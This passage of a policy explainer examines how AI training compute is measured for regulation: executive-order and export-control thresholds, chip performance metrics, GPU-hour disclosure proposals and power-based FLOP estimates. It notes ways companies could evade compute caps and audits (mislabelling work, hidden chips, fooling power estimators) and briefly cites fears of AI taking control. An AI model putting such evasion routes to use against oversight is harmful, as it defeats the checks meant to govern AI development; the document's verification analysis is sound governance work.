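| FP8, counted as two | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| FP8, counted as two, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

Under the order alone, an owner could have argued for the figure in any row, and those figures differ by up to a factor of eight for identical hardware. The proposal ruled out the first and last rows, but the remaining figures still differ by a factor of two because it did not specify a number format.

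The words "theoretical maximum" suggest counting operations in the chip's fastest format, which would put the threshold at 50,500 H100s. But on that reading, the number of chips needed falls whenever manufacturers add a faster format. Nvidia's B300, for example, has a 4-bit format about three times as fast as its FP8. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 44,000 B300s in BF16 but only about 7,000 in the 4-bit format.

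The proposal also raised the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. The second change might have extended coverage to clusters that span several buildings.

The model threshold also changed, perhaps by accident. The order covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the proposal covered a "training run" of that size. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, so a developer who used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, both below the threshold. That argument would fail under the EU rules, which count a model's cumulative training compute.

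The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate of two publicly available models above 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025 and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

The proposal never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not finalised. President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025.

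### How the two thresholds fitted together

A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could train a model up to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, at full speed. At 40% utilisation, this would take 29 days. A smaller cluster could do the same given more time. The table assumes H100s running in BF16.

| H100s | Share of the cluster threshold, by BF16 peak | Days to 10²⁶ at full speed | Days at 40% utilisation |
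|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 | 100% | 11.6 | 29 |
| 50,500 | 50% | 23 | 58 |
| 25,000 | 25% | 47 | 117 |
| 16,384 (Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B) | 16% | 71 | 179 |

A developer with 25,000 H100s could thus have passed 10²⁶ operations in about four months on a cluster that nobody had to report, even if the government rated it by its FP8 peak. The developer would still have had to report the model, but officials could not have relied on the list of reported clusters to find developers who failed to report a model.

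The gap was more serious in another part of the order, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs. Until the department set its own criteria, a run counted only if it required more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold. A foreign customer could have avoided a report by renting a quarter of the chips for four times as long. The cloud company would also have needed the customer's own count of operations, or an assumed utilisation, to apply the 10²⁶ test.

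The cluster threshold was better suited to showing the government where very large training runs could happen quickly. A cluster below the threshold needs at least 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, even at full utilisation, provided that its capacity is rated in the fastest number format the developer trains in.

### Earlier limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s, long before large AI models existed, the United States limited exports of powerful computers based on their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

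Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits. In 1996, exporters needed a licence to ship computers rated above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By early 2002, after several revisions, the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times as high.

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, criticised the system in a December 2000 report, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The office called MTOPS outdated and no longer valid for controlling computing capability. It also objected to rating machines one at a time, because a buyer could link many computers that were each below the limit. Executive Order 14110 reduced this weakness by rating whole networked clusters, although a buyer could still have divided the machines between data centres.

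In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraFLOPS. This measure counts floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Limits of 24 and 70 weighted teraFLOPS still appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule for AI chips and models known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

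Adjusted peak performance is a poor guide to AI training because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, while training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip designed for training can be slow at 64-bit arithmetic and score low even if it trains models quickly. The bureau, an agency of the Commerce Department, therefore needed a different metric when it introduced controls on AI chips in 2022.

### Total processing performance

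The bureau rates AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the bureau uses the speed without sparsity. For the H100:

BF16: 989 × 16 = 15,824

FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The two results are almost identical because the chip runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. A regulator who uses TPP therefore does not need to know which format the buyer will use. The choice of format changed the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of two.

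Stating the order's cluster threshold in TPP would also have resolved its ambiguity. A maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to 800 million TPP if the operations are 8-bit and 1.6 billion if they are 16-bit. If the order had used one of these figures, the same number of H100s would have reached the threshold in either format.

TPP is less consistent outside those two formats. At 64 bits, the H100's peak is about 67 TFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of only about 4,300. The B300 has a TPP of 36,000 in BF16 but about 54,000 in its 4-bit format, because that format is three times as fast as FP8 rather than twice as fast. The bureau uses the highest TPP across formats.

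TPP alone is not enough to convert hardware time into FLOP. An analyst starting from a TPP of 15,824 has to divide by the number of bits to get operations per second, so the result depends on the number format chosen. That result is a peak rate, which must still be multiplied by a utilisation figure. TPP also gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, whereas the European Commission counts them equally.

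The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, just below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100. They also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip) of at least 5.92. The bureau added the density criterion in 2023 so that buyers could not get the same capacity from a larger number of smaller chips.

The same revision removed a test based on the speed of a chip's links to other chips. The 2022 rule had applied only to chips whose links ran at 600 GB/s or more, so Nvidia gave the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, slower links to keep it outside the rule.

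### Capacity caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, with an exception for buyers based in 18 places the administration considered low-risk, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The rule kept the existing strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. For the rest of the world, it capped the total TPP that buyers could receive.

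The caps look arbitrary in TPP, but dividing them by 15,824 gives round numbers of H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default total for one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| An approved company's total in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company's total in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

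The bureau set the company caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It also scheduled the caps to grow eightfold in two years, so they would not have needed the repeated revisions that the MTOPS limits did.

Capacity caps are simple to administer because nobody has to measure how heavily the chips are used. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to add up the total processing performance (TPP) in the purchase orders submitted with licence applications, and to stop counting chips that broke or left the country. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a public dashboard of each country's running total.

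The caps could not keep a country from training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A single buyer with a country's full default allocation of 50,000 H100s could reach that total in about two months at 40% utilisation in BF16. An approved company with 320,000 chips could do it in nine days. For models of that size, the rule relied on a separate threshold.

### The 10²⁶ threshold for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. It applied the same requirement to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

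Unlike SB 53, the rule explained how to count compute. A technical note contained the usual 6PD formula and an instruction to count the operations that each step requires, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". That wording seems to exclude forward passes repeated to save memory, which the European Commission also excludes.

The note also covered teacher models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it, without counting any operation twice. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, partly on unpublished data from a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 15% of the training operations use that data, the total is at least 2.3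 × 10²⁶, but if only 9% do, the total is 3 × 10²⁵ and the model needs no licence. The rule closed most of the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues describe, but developers could have avoided it by keeping the teacher's share of training operations just under 10%.

The threshold could rise without a new rule because the bureau exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. It did so because an adversary would gain little by stealing such a model. To keep the exemption predictable, the bureau would not lower this limit as algorithms improved.

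Developers could also build on published models with a limited amount of extra training. The bureau stated the allowance inconsistently, as 2 × 10²⁵ operations in its explanation and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the regulation. A higher limit was possible under both texts.

The weights threshold again left cloud companies with the problem of converting between hardware-hours and operations. The rule warned them to be suspicious when a customer with a parent company outside the low-risk group trained a model in the United States using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

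### Federal rules since 2025

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before exporters had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Executive Order 14110 had already been revoked, so the 10²⁶ figure remained mainly in state law.

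TPP limits for individual chips predate the AI Diffusion Rule and outlasted it. In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on sales to China by agreeing to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, met both conditions. The bandwidth limit accounts for memory speed, which TPP does not measure and which can affect a chip's useful speed, especially when a model generates text.

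In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns models rather than chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a category of "covered frontier models" under voluntary government oversight, and notes that the order does not require formal licensing or clearance before release.

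## Proposals to count compute in GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

The federal capacity rules rated chips by their capacity, whether or not anyone used them. In 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, proposed counting the hours AI companies use their chips and recording the purpose of each hour. Counting hours doesn't require a utilisation figure. But large companies use several types of chip, and adding up hours across them requires choosing a nominal conversion factor for each type.

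### The case for hardware time

GPU-hours are easier to document than operations, because cloud providers bill for them and a company that shares chips among many teams has to track which job is using which chip. A company also discloses less by reporting hours, since the total doesn't reveal how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on.

Counting all of a company's hardware-hours would also include experiments that the FLOP thresholds miss. The EU and California apply their thresholds to one model at a time, and the European Commission lets providers leave out exploratory research. Yet most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) sees a weakness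 in any policy that only delays large training runs, because researchers can keep using experiments to find better algorithms during the delay, and capabilities can then jump when the runs go ahead.

### Dean and Larsen's GPU-hour log

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme. Under it, AI companies would use a smaller share of their compute to make models more capable, and would prove this through "verified compute allocation disclosures". Each company would log its compute hours, sort them by purpose and publish the shares, and an outside auditor would check them.

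The log has an entry for every workload, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; other jobs and agents that the job started |
| Running models for customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
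| Running models for staff | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Model, number of tokens, transcript, which workloads it monitors |

The company would keep no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

The table has no field for number format or utilisation, so an auditor would need more information to convert the hours into FLOP. But the token counts would help correct the architecture-based estimate, 6PD, which leaves out the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen class generating these answers as running models for staff, so the log would include the number of tokens generated.

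The log also weakens one argument for measuring hardware time, which is that a total of GPU-hours doesn't reveal a model's design. An auditor who has to check what the hours were used for needs to see code, datasets and transcripts, which are at least as sensitive as the parameter and token counts that a FLOP estimate requires. The public would see the shares, the method and descriptions of some projects, but not the log.

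### Sorting the hours

The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to divide its hours into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models internally to help with any of these. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with the hours that fall outside the definition.

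They illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company that is trying to slow down and one for a company that is not.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

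Idle chips are switched off or not in use, such as spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in service. A chip that a job has reserved counts as fully used even if it spends most of the hour waiting for data, so a job running at 10% utilisation looks the same in the log as one running at 50%.

An earlier proposal avoids some of the sorting. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested minimum shares of compute instead of a cap, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. To count towards the safety minimum, a company would have to publish the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, which is simpler than deciding whether the work improved capabilities.

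### Publication and audit

Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks that would give the shares, the method, the ratios used to combine chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be drawn.

The company would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires of large developers. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to move quickly to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial reporting. They still expect some companies to try to get around the rules without openly lying, mainly by using outside compute that the log does not cover or by labelling capabilities work as something else.

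According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see did what the company reported and that the company has no other chips. A perfect log does not help with the second task, because a company that hides a data centre will not log the hours used there.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure. This figure is a forecast, since no company has yet built such a system, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

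How much a 6% error matters depends on whether it is 6% of the share of compute that a company reports using for capabilities work, or 6% of all the company's compute. The estimate of how much the policy would slow AI progress uses a 15% cap on capabilities work. A company that reports using 15% might really be using 15.9% in the first case, or 21% in the second, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows.

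### One unit for different chips

Raw GPU-hours would be easy to exploit. Suppose a company does its capabilities work on 15,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and everything else on 85,000 older H100s. Capabilities work takes exactly 15% of the GPU-hours. A GB200 has 2.53 times the peak throughput of an H100, so weighting the hours by throughput raises the capabilities share to 31%.

Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to convert all hours into a common unit, and suggest H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) weights each chip by its peak throughput, dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second, without sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The next table applies this method to a company that used one million hours on each of four types of chip. The weights for the GB200 and Amazon's Trainium2 come from Epoch AI's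 *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Chip | Weight | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 million |
| Google TPU v7 | about 2.3 | 2.3 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.66 million |
| Total | | 6.5 million |

The four million GPU-hours become 6.5 million H100-equivalent hours. To convert this total to FLOP, an analyst still needs a number format and a utilisation rate. In BF16, the total is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation, which is below the EU's threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 60%, which is above it.

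The weights are nominal factors, because they come from data sheets and depend on a choice of format. For chips without an 8-bit format, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit peak. A chip that matched the H100 in BF16 but had no 8-bit format would therefore count as half an H100, although it could train a BF16 model like Llama 3.1 405B just as fast. Faster formats have the opposite effect and inflate a chip's count. Nvidia's B300 counts as 2.3 H100s by its 8-bit peak, but would count as 3.4 with weights based on total processing performance, the export-control measure, because its 4-bit format is unusually fast.

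Peak throughput is also only one way to compare chips. Another is memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model generates text. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B200, the GPU in GB200 systems. Epoch AI also gives the power each chip draws in a data centre, and rental prices from August 2025 of $1.30 an hour for the H100, $1.60 for the H200 and $3.30 for the GB200. Each of these could serve as a weight:

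| | 8-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Rental price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 1.44 |
| Total for one million hours on each | 4.5 million | 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 3.4 million |

The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory. An hour on either chip counts the same by peak throughput, but customers pay 23% more for an hour on the H200.

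The totals by peak and by bandwidth are only 6% apart, partly by chance, because weighting by bandwidth raises the H200's weight and lowers the GB200's. The share of a company's compute that goes to one kind of work can change much more than the total. If a company does its capabilities work on 15,000 H200s and everything else on 85,000 H100s, the capabilities share is 15% by peak throughput and 20% by bandwidth. The choice of weighting therefore determines whether the company meets a 15% cap, even if its log contains no errors. Dean and Larsen's requirement to publish the conversion ratios would let outsiders see which weighting was used. To recalculate the shares with other ratios, they would also need the hours for each type of chip.

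The right weight for an hour on a chip may depend on the work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips for running models by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that measure, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A company could weight training hours by peak throughput and hours spent serving customers by Li's measure, but then an hour on the same chip would count differently depending on its use, and relabelling a job would change the company's total weighted hours as well as the share assigned to training.

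### Operations on unusual chips

Newer chip designs make the comparison harder. Groq's processors keep data in memory on the chip and have none of the high-bandwidth memory that an H100 uses. A formula that counted only high-bandwidth memory would rate each processor at zero, while one that counted all memory would rate it at 45 H100s, because its on-chip memory moves 150 terabytes per second. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how much training the chip could do.

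Some hardware specialists go further and argue that a FLOP is not the same unit of work on every chip design. They cite a chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI that works directly on larger blocks of numbers, called tensors, instead of breaking a calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications. This lets it do more computation with each piece of data it fetches.

This is a good argument against weights based on peak throughput, but a weaker one against counting FLOP. Whatever a chip's basic step is, it consists of multiplications and additions, and training a model with the same method takes the same number of them on any hardware. Chips differ in how long they wait for data between these operations, and so in their utilisation. Two chips with the same peak throughput can therefore deliver very different amounts of training per hour, but H100-equivalents based on peak throughput would count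 them as equal.

### Epoch AI's estimates for five companies

Epoch AI has used H100-equivalents to estimate how much compute the largest American AI developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
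| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because Epoch AI is unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips among these labs, cloud customers and other uses. Developers also rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the 1.9 gigawatts of power the company had reported. It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divided the power among them.

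It made a second estimate by dividing OpenAI's cloud bills by the price of a GPU-hour. For the end of 2025 the results were close, at 1.74 million from power and 1.64 million from spending. A year earlier they were 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of 32%. A bill is good evidence of hours only when the price is known. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, a range wide enough to change the number of hours calculated from the same bill by a factor of 1.7.

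Anthropic's compute is harder to count in H100-equivalents because it rents a mix of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, in proportions it has not published. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about half of the power. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The estimate depends more on total power, and that figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

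A company that kept Dean and Larsen's log would know what chips it had and would not need this modelling. The estimates are more relevant to Lifland's second task, finding hidden chips. An auditor who suspected that Anthropic had hidden a tenth of its compute could not prove it with an outside estimate, because the upper end of the interval is twice the lower end.

All these figures describe the chips available to each company. Epoch AI does not model how heavily the chips were used, so converting the figures to FLOP would add the usual uncertainty about utilisation.

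### A cap on a share of compute

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) explains that the cap Dean and Larsen have in mind is a percentage of a company's compute. Such a cap does not limit the size of any one training run. For a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, 15% is 261,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) in 11 days in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

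The allowance also grows with the company's total compute. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so 15% of its compute grew 4.5-fold in one year. If idle chips count in the total, as they do in Dean and Larsen's example, a company could raise its allowance by renting old chips and leaving them switched off. An auditor could object to that, but would find it harder to object if the company raised its allowance by cutting prices to attract more customers.

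The same LessWrong post compares the cap with a "deployment lag", under which companies could use only models that are at least some months old to help with AI research. This rule would not require weighting different chips, since any use of a newer model would break it. But auditors would still have to account for all of a company's hardware, because a forbidden model could be running on chips they had not seen. According to the post, compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and combining the two would be ideal.

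### An agreement with limits on FLOP and on hardware

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not think this would be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. One of the two plans they point to is an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement would limit both training compute, measured in FLOP, and hardware, measured in H100-equivalents.

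Two such limits need to fit together. The hardware limit decides which groups of chips inspectors watch, so a group too small to be watched should not be able to complete a forbidden training run in a realistic time. Rearranging the hardware-based formula gives that time:

t = C ÷ (N × H × U)

where C is now the FLOP limit and N the hardware limit in H100-equivalents.

An agreement might ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspection of any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s running in BF16 at 40% utilisation would take five years to reach the FLOP limit. Even in FP8 at an impossible 100% utilisation, they would take a year. The two limits would therefore be consistent, even allowing for ordinary errors in the conversion. Under Executive Order 14110, a cluster at the hardware threshold would reach the training-compute threshold in only 29 days at 40% utilisation.

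The margin could shrink in two ways. If the agreement weighted chips by their 8-bit peak, a developer who managed to train in the B300's 4-bit format could perform up to three times as many operations as the weights implied, which would cut the shortest possible time from a year to four months. A developer could also spread a run over many small sites. Twenty groups of 16 H100s, linked over the internet, would take three months at 40% utilisation if the connections were fast enough. The agreement would therefore have to define a group by whether the chips work together as well as by where they are.

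### What a limit on hours rewards

Any limit on hours gives developers a reason to get more training out of each hour. The table shows how many FLOP a developer could perform within a limit of 7.0 million hours, counted first in raw GPU-hours and then in H100-equivalent hours based on the 8-bit peak.

| Chip, format and utilisation | 7.0 million GPU-hours | 7.0 million H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|
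| H100, BF16, 20% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| H100, BF16, 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, BF16, 60% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, FP8, 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| B300, BF16, 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| B300, FP8, 40% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

For the same number of raw GPU-hours, the most efficient developer in the table performs nine times as many operations as the least efficient. Weighting the hours by chip type removes the advantage of newer chips and reduces the ratio to four. The remaining difference comes from utilisation and number format, which the weights do not include.

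Developers already try to use their chips efficiently because chips are expensive. A limit on hours would strengthen that motive, since a company at the limit could not rent more chips. Some gains would be easy to make. Pedersen and colleagues describe a case in which switching off a forgotten debugging option raised utilisation 2.5-fold, which would allow 2.5 times as much computation within the same limit on hours.

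Under a FLOP limit, these gains would only let developers finish the same run sooner. Better algorithms, which get more capability out of each operation, would help developers under either limit. A regulator could respond by lowering the hour limit every year. To decide how much to lower it, the regulator would have to measure the utilisation that developers actually achieve, which counting in hours was supposed to make unnecessary.

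## Estimating training FLOP from outside: power readings and cloud records

Converting GPU-hours into FLOP would be much more reliable if a regulator could measure the chips' utilisation instead of assuming it. Developers can measure it themselves, but they have reasons to keep their code private, and a regulator may not want to rely on their numbers. An outsider could instead estimate it from the chips' power draw, the cloud provider's records, or activity counters inside the chips.

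### An experiment on two V100s

In 2026 a researcher tested how accurately software could estimate the FLOP of a training run from the machine's sensor readings alone, without access to the training code. The experiment used two Nvidia V100s, chips several generations old that developers once used to train leading models.

It took three inputs: the power each chip drew, how often each chip's memory was active, and how much data passed between the two chips. The method subtracts the energy that went into anything other than arithmetic, then divides the remainder by the energy one operation takes:

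FLOP = (E − a × M − b × T − p × t) ÷ e

| Term | Meaning | How the researcher obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| E | Energy used during the run, minus what idle chips would have used | Power readings, twice a second |
| a × M | Energy for moving M terabytes between each chip's memory and its circuits | M from memory activity, a from calibration |
| b × T | Energy for moving T terabytes between the chips | T from traffic readings, b from calibration |
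| p × t | Fixed overhead power p over a run of t seconds | t from a clock, p from calibration |
| e | Energy per operation | Calibration |

The constant e has the same role as peak throughput and utilisation in the hardware-based formula, but it comes from measurements on runs whose FLOP the researcher already knew.

To produce those runs, the researcher wrote a script that trained small language models on random tokens. Each chip held a full copy of the model, and the chips exchanged data after every step to keep the copies identical. The script ran with 91 combinations of width, depth, text length and other settings, all in the 16-bit format FP16. The researcher dropped three because the chips were active less than 80% of the time, and ran each of the other 88 ten times.

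A tool in PyTorch, a common software library for training models, calculated the true FLOP count by recording the shapes of the matrices during each run and adding up the operations. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOP.

The researcher then fitted the constants to a random two-thirds of the workloads and estimated the FLOP of the remaining third. Repeating this with 200 random splits gave the following errors.

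| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Equation with all three inputs | 15.1% |
| Equation without the traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Equation with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

These median errors are far smaller than the threefold range that comes from assuming a utilisation between 20% and 60%, and well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers. But with all three inputs, the estimates for many workloads were off by more than 20%. Deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

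### Why power alone did better than three inputs

The power reading already includes the energy used to move data. All 88 workloads trained language models in FP16 on busy chips, so the energy for memory traffic probably rose roughly in step with the arithmetic, and the single constant e could cover both.

The memory input was also crude, because it showed how often the memory was active but not how much data moved. The researcher estimated the amount of data by assuming the chip's maximum rate of 900 gigabytes per second, which is a nominal factor much like an assumed utilisation. Adding a constant for an unreliable input can make an equation fit the calibration workloads more closely but do worse on new ones. Traffic between the chips made no difference to the error, perhaps because it took little energy. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

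The neural network had the smallest error, which makes it harder to conclude that power is all an inspector needs. It used all three inputs, ratios between them, and the length of the run. The researcher did not train a network on power alone, so the smaller error could come from the extra inputs or from the network's ability to fit curves that the equation cannot.

### From two V100s to a large cluster

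The general method is to run training jobs of known size on a particular chip, measure the energy they use, and use the result to estimate other jobs on the same kind of chip. This should carry over to current chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) compared several Nvidia A100s and found that the energy per operation agreed to within 2–3%. This provides some support for the method, since a regulator might not have to calibrate every chip in a data centre. They did not measure how well a calibration transfers between chip models or cooling systems.

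The V100 constants would be useless for other chips, and the error would probably be larger for runs that mix number formats. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold across formats and data. Even within FP16 it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, partly because the values being processed affect how much of the circuitry switches. At those rates, 10²⁵ operations would take between 3.1 and 6.1 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who read 4.5 gigawatt-hours from the meter could conclude only that the run used between 7.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

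The V100 results suggest that ordinary training runs differ from each other by less than this. But the V100 models trained on random tokens, so the numbers inside them may not resemble those in a model that has learned from real text. Measuring for longer would average out random noise in the meter, but it would not correct an error in the energy per operation, which affects the whole total.

Reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate, because the model generates text, which requires fetching much more data per operation than pre-training does. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work that found that reading from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from the small memory beside its circuits. A power estimate calibrated on pre-training would count some of that energy as arithmetic and overestimate the FLOP. Memory readings didn't help on the V100s,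 but they might be worth including for reinforcement learning.

A large cluster also has equipment that two chips on a workbench do not. A reading from a building's power meter includes the power used for cooling, power conversion, storage, and chips that are waiting or doing other jobs. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their analysis beyond one chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* predicts power from utilisation, rather than the reverse, and tests its model only for training limited mainly by arithmetic speed.

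The V100 readings came from the chips' own sensors, which an inspector might not trust on a developer's machines. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) avoids this problem by using separate hardware to measure the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a much newer chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that even with a tamper-proof meter, an inspector who knew only the power and the declared format could not rule out hidden work equal to everything the chip could have done in that format. This is a worst case, and a real operator might be unable to hide that much. Several further checks, combined with assumptions about the hidden work, lower the limit to about 6% of the chip's capacity, but one of those checks requires a trusted reading of the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet obtain.

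For now, power readings look most useful for checking a cooperative developer's figure. If readings from a calibrated meter imply 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer reported 3 × 10²⁴, the regulator has good reason to ask questions, but if the developer reported 9 × 10²⁴, the difference may be ordinary error.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many AI developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud providers, which keep detailed records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies, public information and interviews with providers to examine which of those records could help a regulator.

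| Type of record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
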